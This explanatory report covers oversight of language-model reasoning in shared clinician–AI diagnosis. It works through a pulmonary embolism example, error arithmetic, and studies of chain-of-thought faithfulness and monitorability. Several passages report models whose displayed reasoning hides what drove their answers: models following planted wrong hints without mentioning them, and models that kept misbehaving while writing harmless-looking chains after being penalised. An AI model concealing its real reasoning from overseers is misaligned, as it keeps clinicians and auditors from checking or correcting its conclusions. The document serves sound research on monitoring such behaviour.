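# Oversight of a Language Model's Reasoning in Shared Clinician–AI Diagnosis: Who Checks It and How

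## The shared diagnostic process and the points where it can be checked

Diagnosis means finding the health problem that explains a patient's symptoms. Clinicians now share part of that work with language models, which are AI systems trained on text to produce text, including diagnoses and the reasons for them. Many of these models write out intermediate steps, so a doctor can read the reasoning as well as the conclusion. In principle, the doctor can then find a false step and correct it before anyone acts on it. How often that happens depends on which steps the system displays and whether the person reading them can recognize a false one.

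### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) sets out the usual picture of diagnosis as a cycle. A clinician gathers findings from the patient's history, a physical examination, tests and colleagues' opinions. The clinician then interprets them as a whole, forms a working diagnosis and asks whether the information is sufficient. If it is not, the cycle starts again.

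Interpretation usually begins with a summary of a sentence or two, such as "a 58-year-old woman, ten days after a knee replacement, with sudden breathlessness and a swollen calf." A finding that the clinician leaves out of the summary tends to be missing from all the later reasoning. The differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings, follows from the summary. For each condition, the clinician asks what the history and examination should show if the patient had it, checks whether they do, and revises the probabilities.

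The next test is worth ordering if its result could change what the clinician does and the benefit of that change outweighs the harm of the test. For diseases that kill quickly, such as pulmonary embolism, the National Academies put the threshold for testing very low. The aim is to reduce doubt enough to choose a treatment sensibly, without waiting for certainty.

### Where the language model comes in

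A model can now contribute at each of these stages. *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots* (Ruprecht, 2026) reported that doctors use chatbots to look up evidence, upload patient records to get more tailored answers, and have the software draft summaries of visits and long hospital stays. Epocrates, a medical reference service, described the results of a trial at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, in which a model read each note as the clinician typed it and flagged concerns about diagnosis or treatment. Research systems go further. According to Nature Asia, MIRA, an AI agent that works inside an isolated copy of an electronic health record, interviews a simulated patient, orders tests from a menu of more than 85,000 options and interprets the results.

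The order of work varies too. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, distinguish three arrangements in the research literature. The physician may receive the model's answer together with the case and review it, commit to a judgment before seeing the model's suggestions, or consult the model only when help seems useful.

Products also differ in how much of the model's reasoning they show the clinician. The chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before or alongside its answer. Some products show all of it, which can mean pages of text that include abandoned ideas. Others show a summary, which is quicker to read but may omit the step that went wrong. A clinician can also ask for an explanation after the answer appears, and the model then writes new text, which need not repeat anything in the original chain. "Displayed reasoning" here means whichever of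 these the clinician sees. Its faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what produced the answer, is separate from its medical correctness.

### A wrong step that sounds right

In an invented case, a woman with a knee replacement has a swollen, tender calf and a heart rate of 112 beats per minute. She takes no anticoagulant. Her doctor thinks the most likely explanation is a pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lungs. A blood test measures her D-dimer, a protein fragment released when the body breaks down a clot, at 410 micrograms per litre, below the usual cutoff of 500. The model writes that the D-dimer is normal and that pulmonary embolism is therefore excluded.

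This would be sound for most patients. Under the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology guideline led by Creager (2026), a D-dimer below the threshold effectively excludes embolism when the pretest probability (the chance of disease before the test result is known) is under 50 percent. Fewer than one in ten patients evaluated for embolism turn out to have it, so the rule applies to nearly everyone who gets the test. Above 50 percent, the doctor should order imaging, normally a CT scan of the lung arteries. The American College of Cardiology's *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* (2026) gives the same division in plain language.

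This patient has a high probability of pulmonary embolism according to the Wells score, a common tool for estimating it. She gets 3 points for signs of a clot in the leg, 1.5 for her heart rate, 1.5 for recent surgery and 3 because embolism is more likely than any other diagnosis. Her total is 9, and any score above 6 counts as high.

The reason for the condition is arithmetic. Suppose the D-dimer test is raised in 95 percent of patients with an embolism and normal in 34.5 percent of patients without one. The first figure is the low end of what *Assessing D-dimer test specificity for pulmonary embolism diagnosis in emergency departments* gives as commonly reported. The second comes from *Utilization of CT Pulmonary Angiography in Suspected Pulmonary Embolism*, a small hospital study. For every 1,000 patients tested:

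| Chance of embolism before the test | Normal D-dimer, embolism present | Normal D-dimer, no embolism | Chance of embolism after a normal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 311 | 1.6% |
| 37.4% | 19 | 216 | 8.0% |
| 50% | 25 | 173 | 12.7% |

The middle row uses the share of high-scoring patients who had clots in *Ruling out Pulmonary Embolism in Patients with High Pretest Probability* (Akhter, Kline and colleagues, 2018). A Wells score above 6 evidently does not guarantee a probability above one half. The accepted miss rate for ruling out embolism is 2 percent. The same normal result meets that standard in the first row but falls well short of it in the other two.

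The size of the problem depends on the test. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* assumes a much better D-dimer assay, one whose normal result is a hundred times rarer in patients with embolism than in patients without. On that assumption, a normal result would be enough to rule out embolism up to a pretest probability of about 65 percent. Direct evidence is less encouraging, but there is very little of it. The same review describes 24 patients whom doctors scanned despite a D-dimer under 500, probably because they strongly suspected embolism, and three of them had one. Akhter and colleagues found 16 high-scoring patients with both a normal D-dimer and a negative CT scan, and two of them still had clots. These samples are too small to show more than the direction of the effect. *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings*, which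 pooled individual patients from many studies, found an effect in the same direction, with D-dimer strategies missing more cases in groups where embolism was more common.

The model's sentence has a respectable defence, but the output goes straight to "therefore" without giving that defence or its limits. The YEARS rule applies the cutoff of 500 to patients with signs of a leg clot or in whom embolism is the most likely diagnosis, and this patient's 410 is below it. Creager notes that the rule was safe at all levels of probability in the first YEARS cohort. But the later randomized trial enrolled only patients with a probability below 50 percent, and the guideline's firm recommendation for patients above that level is still a scan.

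A clinician who compares the output with the chart will find nothing wrong, because the laboratory value and the cutoff are both correct. To catch the error, the clinician must know that the rule has a condition and must have estimated this patient's probability independently of the D-dimer. Three of her nine points rest on the doctor's own suspicion. If nobody recorded that suspicion, a model working from the record could count 6 points, call her risk moderate, and apply the rule correctly to the wrong score. The full chain of thought might show that count, or show that the model never made one, but a one-line summary probably would do neither.

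This is a step error, meaning a false statement or invalid inference in one step of the reasoning, whether or not the final answer is right. Most patients like her with a normal D-dimer do not have an embolism. Based on the middle row of the table, a doctor who followed the model and sent such patients home would be correct in about eleven of twelve cases, and would not discover the error from those outcomes.

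### Who is in a position to check

The treating clinician is closest to the step being checked and may be the only checker who has examined the leg. A supervising physician can bring more experience but often works from a trainee's account of the patient. Another model can compare every step with the guideline, in every case and at any hour, but it reads the same record as the first model, so it will also lack the suspicion missing from that record.

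The hospital chooses the software, decides what the screen shows and can count errors over thousands of cases, which no single doctor can do. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) describes the work of researchers who want health systems to build such monitoring, covering safety and efficiency as well as diagnostic accuracy. But a hospital can only monitor what it knows about, and doctors who spoke to Ruprecht said that many doctors use chatbots their employers have not authorized.

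The developer can test a model before release and retrain it when a pattern of mistakes appears. The regulator decides which products may enter the market and for what use. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared UpDoc, which gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes within targets and limits that clinicians set (Hindustan Times, *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*). Neither the developer nor the regulator is present when the model writes its sentence about the D-dimer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, contrasts unassisted reasoning, which belongs to an identified licensed clinician, with algorithmic support, where accountability is spread across developers, deployers and users.

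### When the checker is less accurate than the model

In diagnosis, it is no longer safe to assume that the checker knows better than the model, as much of the thinking about oversight does. Researchers at Harvard and Stanford compared OpenAI's o1-preview with physicians on 76 real emergency cases, at three points between arrival and admission. Two doctors graded the assessments without knowing which came from the model. Narang reports that the model matched or beat the physicians at every point, with its widest lead at triage, where information is scarcest. In another comparison, which Hindustan Times puts at 311 cases, MIRA reached the right diagnosis in 87.8 percent of cases and physicians in 78.1 percent. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* points out that newer models have superseded o1-preview and that MIRA's base model is already out of date, so both results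 probably understate what is now possible.

There are serious objections to reading these figures as a general ranking. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* makes the bluntest one, that text-only comparisons favor the AI because another clinician has already examined the patient and written up what matters. This objection applies most to tidy case vignettes and less to the emergency study, which used records as they stood. Adam Rodman, one of the study's authors, told Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data". But somebody wrote those records too, and Rodman concedes to Narang that models are poor at the parts of diagnosis that involve examining patients and gathering information from many sources.

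In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases and found them weakest at differential diagnosis and stronger at final diagnosis and management. A model's list of possible diagnoses may therefore need closer checking than its final diagnosis.

MIRA itself is [a research system that hospitals do not use](placeholder)

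, as the biologist Alfonso Valencia stressed in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026). Many clinicians do use software that answers questions. Monthly users of OpenEvidence, one such service, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 13.9 percent of physicians' queries concerned diagnosis, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* About 70 percent of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics, and clinicians in their first ten years of practice asked the most. Many of the people reading the answers are therefore outside their own field or early in their careers, and poorly placed to notice that a rule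 about D-dimer is missing a condition.

Simple arithmetic shows what a check is worth. Let p be the share of outputs that contain an error and d the share of those errors that the checker catches and puts right. Then p × (1 − d) remains. The checker will also spoil some correct outputs by changing them to wrong ones. If s is the share of correct outputs that suffer this, the residual error is:

p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × s

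MIRA's result gives p = 0.122, or 122 wrong diagnoses in 1,000 cases. A checker who corrects half of them and overrules no correct diagnoses leaves 61 errors. If the same checker also wrongly overrules 5 percent of the 878 correct diagnoses, that adds 44 errors, for a total of 105. At 10 percent the total is 149, which is worse for patients than no check. The break-even rate is about 7 percent. It falls to 2.6 percent for a model that errs in only 5 percent of cases, so the more accurate the model, the less often a checker can wrongly overrule it before the check does net harm.

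A second checker helps less when both checkers tend to miss the same errors. If each catches half the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss a quarter. But if both believe that a normal D-dimer always excludes embolism, the second will not catch an embolism that the first wrongly ruled out on that basis.

A checker less accurate than the model can still help by correcting some of the model's errors and leaving its other diagnoses alone. Physicians in the MIRA comparison would have left 219 errors in 1,000 cases if they had substituted their own diagnoses throughout, but a checker doesn't have to replace every diagnosis. Sánchez argues that humans and algorithms fail in different ways, which would make this kind of correction possible, though that is partly a conceptual proposal. The evidence so far is mixed. In an analysis of 52 studies that Hindustan Times cites, clinicians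 with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the human–AI teams beat both the human and the AI working separately.

*Correction for the editor: in the paragraph beginning "MIRA itself is", the link markup around "a research system that hospitals do not use" is a slip. Keep the words and delete the brackets and "(placeholder)".*

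## Whether the displayed steps show how the model reached its answer

Suppose the doctor in the embolism case notices that the model left out a condition of the D-dimer rule. Striking out that step can be expected to change the conclusion only if the model used the D-dimer result to reach "no embolism". The model may have relied on something else, such as the fact that most patients described in similar words turn out not to have a clot, and then produced the sentence that usually accompanies such a conclusion. In that case, correcting the sentence would leave the cause of the error in place. Even a flawless set of steps is weak support for an answer the model reached in some other way.

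Displayed steps are faithful if they show how the model reached its answer. A medically correct step may not be faithful. For example, "Her D-dimer is below 500" can be true, readable and relevant, yet have played no part in the model's answer. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, found remarkably few studies of how models reach conclusions, as opposed to how often the conclusions are right. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) lists faithfulness as the clearest gap in current grading methods.

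### How an answer can part from its explanation

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs a fixed sequence of calculations to choose each one. On an easy question, a single run may be enough for the model to favor an answer before it writes any reasoning, and the chain of thought then justifies that answer. On a harder question, the model may need its written steps, but another detail in the prompt, such as the patient's sex, can still influence the choice of many tokens without appearing in the written reasoning.

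Two general tests from 2023 set the pattern for later work. Turpin and colleagues showed that cues in a prompt could change a model's answer without being mentioned in its explanation. Lanham and colleagues cut the model's chain of thought short, paraphrased it and deleted steps to see whether the answer depended on it.

### An audit that edits the chain and the question

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) adapted these methods to medicine. They tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions with fixed answer options: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU. Eleven were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nine of these were ordinary models, four of them with extra medical training, and the other two were trained to reason at length. The remaining three were closed commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude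 Haiku 4.5. Each model answered 200 questions from each set, first as written and then after various automatic edits.

Some edits change the chain but not the question. The researchers remove the answer from the chain the model wrote, then keep only the first quarter, half or three quarters of the steps, delete a step, alter a number, swap two neighboring steps, insert an irrelevant remark or reword a phrase. The model continues from the altered text. If the answer depends on the chain, damaging the chain should reduce the model's accuracy.

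Other edits change the question, and the model starts afresh. The researchers drop a sentence, change the patient's age or sex, add an irrelevant fact, turn "reports" into "does not report", reverse a word such as "mild" or "severe", or alter a time phrase. For the changes to age, sex, negation and severity, they record whether the new chain contains the new information and whether the final answer differs from the original one. That gives four possible outcomes. For 100 imagined edits, with results close to the average in the study, they might look like this:

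| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chain registers the edit | 7 | 3 |
| Chain does not register the edit | 73 | 17 |

In 7 cases the chain included the new fact but the answer stayed the same, which may be medically sound. In 3 cases the chain included the fact and the answer changed. In 73 cases neither happened, which Xu and colleagues call decoupling. The Chain-Decoupling Rate is the share of all 100 edits with this outcome, here 73 percent. In the remaining 17 cases the answer changed although the chain contained no trace of the edit.

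In one of the paper's examples of decoupling, Llama-3.1-8B is asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness and correctly picks acetazolamide. The researchers then change "acute" to "chronic", and chronic mountain sickness is a different disease. The new reasoning chain begins by equating mountain sickness with "acute mountain sickness (AMS)", discusses the treatment of AMS and arrives at acetazolamide again.

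Over the eleven open-weight models, the measured rate was 72.9 percent. Nine of the eleven fell between 68 and 96 percent. The table gives the average and four of the models, in percent of edits:

| Model | Registers edit, same answer | Registers edit, new answer | Does not register, same answer (decoupling) | Does not register, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.9 | 4.1 |
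| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8 | 3.7 | 71.9 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 8B) | 5.9 | 7.5 | 50.9 | 35.8 |
| Meditron-7B | 13.5 | 8.4 | 25.6 | 52.5 |
| All eleven | 7.6 | 2.9 | 72.9 | 16.6 |

Meditron-7B has the lowest rate, but only because its answers so often changed without any sign of the edit in the chain, so a low rate is not in itself a good sign. BioMistral-7B and one other medical model have high rates, but their chains were about 21 words long, compared with about 160 for the panel, which left little room to register anything. Without those two models, the average rate is 68.5 percent.

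Damaging the chain made almost no difference to accuracy. The median change across all 14 models was about zero, and 11 stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. When the nine ordinary open-weight models answered directly, without being asked to reason, the median model scored 0.4 points higher than with a chain, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1 points higher.

### How much the audit proves

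An unchanged answer is not necessarily a mistake. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5 percent of them, neither saw a clear reason to change the original answer. That figure includes questions they found ambiguous, though they often disagreed about which were ambiguous. They never agreed that an edit clearly called for a different answer. Acetazolamide, for example, may well remain the best of the four options for the chronic disease too. Xu and colleagues accept this, but argue that a faithful reasoning chain should reflect the changed fact even when the answer should stay the same.

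That argument is weaker than it looks, because a good explanation leaves out what doesn't matter. If a question depends on a drug's mechanism, the chain can omit the patient's new age without losing anything relevant. The scoring rule looks for the new word in the chain, so it also misses cases where the model considered the change without mentioning it. It does catch most paraphrases. When the researchers instead had a language model judge whether the chain used the new information, the average rose only from 72.9 to 74.3 percent.

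A deeper problem is that the Chain-Decoupling Rate doesn't test the link between the chain and the answer. It compares only the question with the chain and the old answer with the new one. In the mountain sickness example, the link between chain and answer looks sound, because the chain is about acute mountain sickness and the answer is right for that condition. The chain could accurately record the reasoning of a model that overlooked a word. A clinician who compared the chain with the question would see the mistake at once, so reading the chain would be useful.

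The cases in the right-hand column are more worrying for anyone who relies on the text. Edits changed the answer 19.5 percent of the time, but the edit showed up in the chain in only 2.9 of those points, about one case in seven. The models always picked the most likely next token, so chance variation probably doesn't explain the new answers. Something about the edit, even if only its wording, changed them, and a reader of the chain usually couldn't tell what. The two clinicians also reviewed 75 changed answers, and both judged 10 of them harmful. In one, a patient with signs resembling sepsis was classified as non-urgent after an edit to demographic details.

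The tests on damaged chains could in principle show whether the model's answer depends on its chain, but the damage was mild. The accuracy comparison used chains with half the steps removed, one step missing, one number slightly changed, two steps swapped or an irrelevant remark added. Some of these remarks were about mathematics, such as a reminder about the order of operations. None of the edits introduced a false clinical inference. A doctor whose notes had lost a line would probably reach the same diagnosis, and the model still had the full question. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that ignores its chain from one that repairs it.

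Xu and colleagues call a chain "decorative" if it does not cause the final answer. They consider this a weaker criticism than calling the chain unfaithful, which would mean that it misdescribes what did cause the answer. They acknowledge that a decorative chain may still help a reader check the answer. The evidence for even this weaker criticism comes mostly from old and small models. The open-weight models have 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than leading systems. For the three closed models, the researchers had stored only the answer letter after each edit, so the 72.9 percent figure does not cover them.

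In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. They asked for up to five reasoning steps, each with a supporting quotation from the question. Then they blanked out the evidence for one step at a time and asked the question again. On average, this changed the answer for only about one step in ten.

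That is easy to overinterpret because, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* points out, removing one step cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one. For example, one question describes a baby with recurrent infections, silver hair and large vacuoles in the white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. Hiding the silver hair still leaves two clues. Afolabi and colleagues also found that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong, and took this as a likely sign of unfaithfulness. But each model had originally got only 8 to 14 questions wrong, so the correction rate rests on very few cases, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

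Their test with hints is more convincing. When they added a line to the prompt naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose it in 74 to 85 percent of cases. The explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's did about half the time. The hint clearly changed many of these answers while the explanation gave other reasons, which is unfaithfulness in the full sense. These models were also much stronger than those in the audit by Xu and colleagues. Newer models seem to resist some of the older traps. When the worked examples in the prompt always had the correct answer in position B, the three models hardly ever followed the pattern to a wrong answer.

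### When the model needs its written steps

It isn't surprising that a chain has little influence if the model can answer without it, so it matters how often models can do clinical work without one. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with step-by-step answers from 95 models on 87 tasks, drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Each model's average score was compared under both conditions, and asking for steps lowered it for 82 models (86.3 percent). GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. The other 13 models gained at most 2.2 points.

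Stronger models lost less than weaker ones. The loss was larger when the chain was longer and smaller when it kept to medical concepts in the source text. Many of the tasks consist of extracting facts, assigning codes or summarizing, which require little reasoning. The comparison is also least informative about models such as DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason before answering, because they may still do so when told to return only the answer. The result is a reason not to assume that visible steps make an answer more accurate, but it doesn't show that steps are useless for a difficult diagnosis.

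On hard problems, there is a good theoretical reason to expect the displayed steps to show how the model reached its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base this argument on how these models are built. While the model calculates one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The model can bring a late result back to an early layer and build on it only by writing it as a token and reading it back in. A problem that needs a long series of dependent steps therefore forces the model to use its chain of thought as working memory, which by default is in language people can read.

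Emmons and colleagues extended the argument in 2025, noting that earlier examples of unfaithful chains came from tasks the models could do without reasoning. They argued that a chain becomes informative once the task requires reasoning. In their experiments, models struggled to do such tasks while keeping the relevant reasoning out of the text. On this view, the audit by Xu and colleagues tested the wrong kind of question. It found that direct answers were just as accurate as answers given after a chain, which would explain why the chains had so little effect.

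The argument has a gap, which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge: some of the reasoning has to appear in the chain, but not necessarily all the reasoning that matters. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) expresses this in an equation. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain, O the model's output and Y some property of the output that the reader cares about. Then

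I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

A model's chain of thought can give information about its output beyond what the prompt gives. Some of this information may concern the property of interest, and the rest concerns other features of the output. If the task requires the chain, the total must be greater than zero, but all of it may concern those other features. For example, a chain could reveal a great deal about which drug the model will recommend but nothing about whether the dose is safe for the patient's kidneys.

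Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, looked for such a gap in medical diagnosis. Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. One task was to sort patients into ten thyroid conditions from 22 attributes, including sex, medication and laboratory values. Reasoning made the model much more accurate on this task. The researchers then kept only cases where the model had a less than 1 percent chance of answering correctly without a chain of thought. In those cases, the reasoning can't have been a justification added after the model had already reached the correct answer.

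Researchers measured the influence of an attribute by running each case many times with the attribute in the prompt and many times without it. If the model is right in 50 of 100 runs when the prompt gives the patient's sex and in 40 of 100 when it doesn't, then at least 10 of the 50 correct answers, or 20 percent, depended on that information. The minimum share of correct answers that depended on an attribute is (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, where p₁ is the success rate with the attribute and p₀ the rate without it. The true share may be higher, since sex could also have contributed to some of the other 40 correct answers.

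In the thyroid cases, this minimum averaged 19 percent for sex and 24 percent for a record entry labeled "query on thyroxine". A faithful set of chains should show the model using each attribute at least that often. A second language model classified whether each chain used an attribute or merely copied it out with the rest of the record, and it found almost no use of either attribute. About 95 percent of the thyroid labels the researchers checked matched their own. On a second diagnostic task, with 48 possible diseases, the chains also left out much of the influence of sex and age.

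One possible explanation is that the attribute affected the answer only at the end, separately from the chain. Bürger and colleagues tested this by taking chains written without the attribute and finding the point where the model had settled on an answer. At that point they inserted the attribute into the prompt, keeping the earlier chain fixed. This reproduced only about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have acted while the model was writing the chain, probably by biasing many steps a little. The steps were needed and shaped the answer, but they omitted part of what had influenced them.

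These diagnoses were correct, and a patient's sex can be a legitimate reason for preferring one thyroid condition to another. But the displayed steps did not disclose its influence, and the same omission would hide an illegitimate one. The largest model tested had 31 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the largest systems behave the same way. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites one set of evaluations by other researchers that rated most current frontier models as fairly, but not perfectly, open to this kind of monitoring.

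Bürger and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile their result with that of Emmons and colleagues. They expect a factor to appear in the chain when dealing with it takes many steps in a row, as it very likely did in the earlier experiments. If they are right, a long dose calculation would probably leave a trace in the text, but a slight tendency to take breathlessness less seriously in a young woman would probably not. A clinician who finds a consideration in the chain has some evidence that the model used it, but can conclude little from its absence.

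### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users see

All these studies used text from the model itself, but users of the leading commercial models now get less. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but it is off by default on Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Users who ask for the internal reasoning in the answer may get a refusal.

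OpenAI has a similar policy. According to its guide to reasoning models, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, it does not expose raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request. It gives safety as the reason in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which was written for the older o3 and o4-mini models. Anthropic cites preventing misuse.

Customers used to have wider access to models' full reasoning. AWS's guide to Claude models, *Extended thinking*, says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but that customers had to contact their account team to get the same from Claude 4 models. Open-weight models still provide raw chains of thought, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, as *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes. A hospital that wanted complete chains could run such a model itself, though it might have to accept a weaker one.

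Another argument for hiding the chain is that it could protect oversight. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites experiments in which developers penalized bad reasoning in the chain during training. The models kept up the bad behavior but wrote chains that looked harmless. If every customer can read the chain, the company has a reason to make it presentable, and polishing it could remove what made it informative. This argument supports letting someone else, such as the developer or an outside auditor, inspect the raw chain, but the doctor still couldn't check it.

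The company that built the medical product also affects what the doctor sees, because it decides whether to request a summary and whether to display it. In the embolism case, a summary might read "assessed clinical probability and reviewed the D-dimer". The doctor can't tell from this whether the model counted the points for clinical suspicion, which diagnoses it considered and dropped, or whether the reasoning behind a smooth sentence was careful or confused. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a reader can't check this without the original.

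A clinician can do a crude version of the audit by changing a fact in the case and asking again. If the model still rules out embolism with the D-dimer result removed, that result was not essential to its conclusion. One such trial proves little, because other findings may support the same answer and the model may respond differently on another run. Bürger and colleagues drew a thousand or more chains for each estimate. A developer or a large hospital could do this before putting a product into use, but a doctor with a patient waiting could not. At the bedside, the doctor can check whether each displayed statement is true and whether it supports the next one, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

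## Checking individual steps with experts and with other models

To check a chain of thought step by step, someone first divides it into steps, and a checker then judges each one separately. Few doctors have time for this, so researchers often have a second language model, called a model judge, judge the steps and ask a clinician to recheck a sample.

### Turning a chain into labels

Researchers could split the chain in the embolism case into three steps: the D-dimer is 410, that is below the cutoff of 500, and pulmonary embolism is therefore excluded. A good judge would mark the first two correct and the last one wrong, because the patient's high pretest probability makes the inference invalid, so the chain would have one error in three steps. If the model had written the whole chain as one sentence and the researchers had split by sentence, the same reasoning would have one error in one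 step.

A step missing from the model's reasoning gets no label. The reasoning here did not include an estimate of how likely an embolism was before the test, and a judge can penalize that omission only by flagging the conclusion that depended on it.

*MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade medical reasoning, allows two labels, correct and wrong. Other audits add "uncertain" for steps the judge can't decide. The step-error rate leaves those out:

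step-error rate = wrong steps / (wrong steps + correct steps)

The error rate leaves out steps the judge marks as uncertain, so a chain with six correct steps, two wrong ones and one uncertain one has a rate of 2/8, or 25 percent. This keeps a judge's uncertainty from counting against the model. But if a judge marks all the hard steps as uncertain, the rate covers only the easy ones.

### Better answers, worse steps

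Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, used this rate to study distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one. Distilled models are cheap to run, which would suit a hospital that hosts its own. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote out solutions to training questions from MedQA, which come from US medical licensing exams, and the student, Qwen3-8B, trained on those solutions. The researchers tested the student on the 1,273 MedQA test questions before and after this training.

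The training worked by the usual measures. Accuracy rose from 72.9 to 76.3 percent on single answers, and from 74.7 to 84.4 percent when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each question. The student's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely.

The audit used one chain per question. A fixed rule split each chain into steps at numbered lines, or at paragraphs if there were no numbers, and kept at most 12 steps. The judge, Kimi-K2.6, received the question, the options, the correct answer and a single step, but never the whole chain, so a persuasive overall argument couldn't lead it to accept a false step. It was told to ignore tone, fluency and hedging and to decide only whether the medical content was wrong. This mattered because the student wrote smoother prose after training.

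| | Correct steps | Wrong steps | Uncertain steps | Step-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 7,081 | 3,117 | 997 | 30.6% |
| Student after training | 4,058 | 4,113 | 791 | 50.3% |
| Teacher | 5,700 | 1,194 | 301 | 17.3% |

Part of the rise comes from shorter chains. Wrong steps per question increased from about 2.4 to 3.2, while correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2.

The step-error rate rose from 22.1 to 37.5 percent even on the 784 questions where the student's chain reached the right option both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the rise. Exam scoring checks only which option the model picked. A chain can reach the right option and still misstate how the right disease works, make a mistake that a later step undoes, or wrongly dismiss a disease that was never the answer but that the next patient in a clinic might have.

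The student also didn't need better reasoning to score higher. In the 64-answer vote, training turned 159 questions from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. In 123 of the 159, the correct option had already been the runner-up before training.

The judge may have marked more steps wrong after training because it disliked the new style. To test this, the researchers rewrote the old chains as flowing prose and the new ones as numbered outlines, and a gap of 18.6 percentage points remained. With the correct answer hidden, the judge marked 28.8 percent of steps wrong before training and 46.2 percent after. When the chains were split by sentence, the rates were 60.1 and 77.5 percent. The rate was higher after training in every test, but changing how the chains were split roughly doubled the original student's rate, so "half of all steps are wrong" would be a poor summary of the study.

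When the judge could see the answer, the error rate seemed to rise most in steps that raised or weighed a possible diagnosis, from 31.1 to 61.8 percent. When the judge couldn't see the answer, the rate rose only from 33.2 to 43.3 percent, and the paired comparison showed that this rise could have been due to chance. The judge had probably marked some reasonable alternatives as errors because it had seen the final diagnosis. Anyone who audits a differential diagnosis already knowing the final diagnosis risks doing the same.

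Steps with hedging words such as "may" or "possibly" were about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong, both before and after training, so a reader could use them to find the weaker steps in a chain. But the student hedged about as often after training as before, so a reader could not tell from the hedging that the chains had got worse overall.

The effect was smaller in larger students. Errors rose from 31.5 to 37.9 percent in Qwen3-14B and from 22.8 to 30.6 percent in Qwen3-32B. Mistral-7B, which started out weak, improved in both its answers and its steps. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the problem arises in students that are good enough to copy the form of expert reasoning but lack the knowledge to fill it in. The study tested small distilled models and doesn't establish that the largest systems have the same problem, but it shows that a developer can't infer the quality of a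 model's steps from the accuracy of its answers.

### How far the judge agrees with clinicians

The researchers also had one clinical expert label 150 steps without knowing which model had written them, and ran two other judges on the first 500 questions.

| Who labeled the steps | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| GLM-4-32B | 9.7% | 17.3% | 6.9% |
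| Hunyuan-A13B | 18.2% | 26.0% | 12.7% |
| Clinical expert, 150 steps | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

All four raters rank the three sources in the same order, which is what the study needs, but they disagree widely about how often the steps are wrong. The expert found almost nothing wrong with the teacher's steps, while Kimi flagged about one in six, so Kimi may well reject many acceptable steps. The expert's figures aren't fully independent of Kimi's, because the researchers weighted the sample to match the proportions in Kimi's labels. The study also used only one expert, so we can't tell how much a second would have differed.

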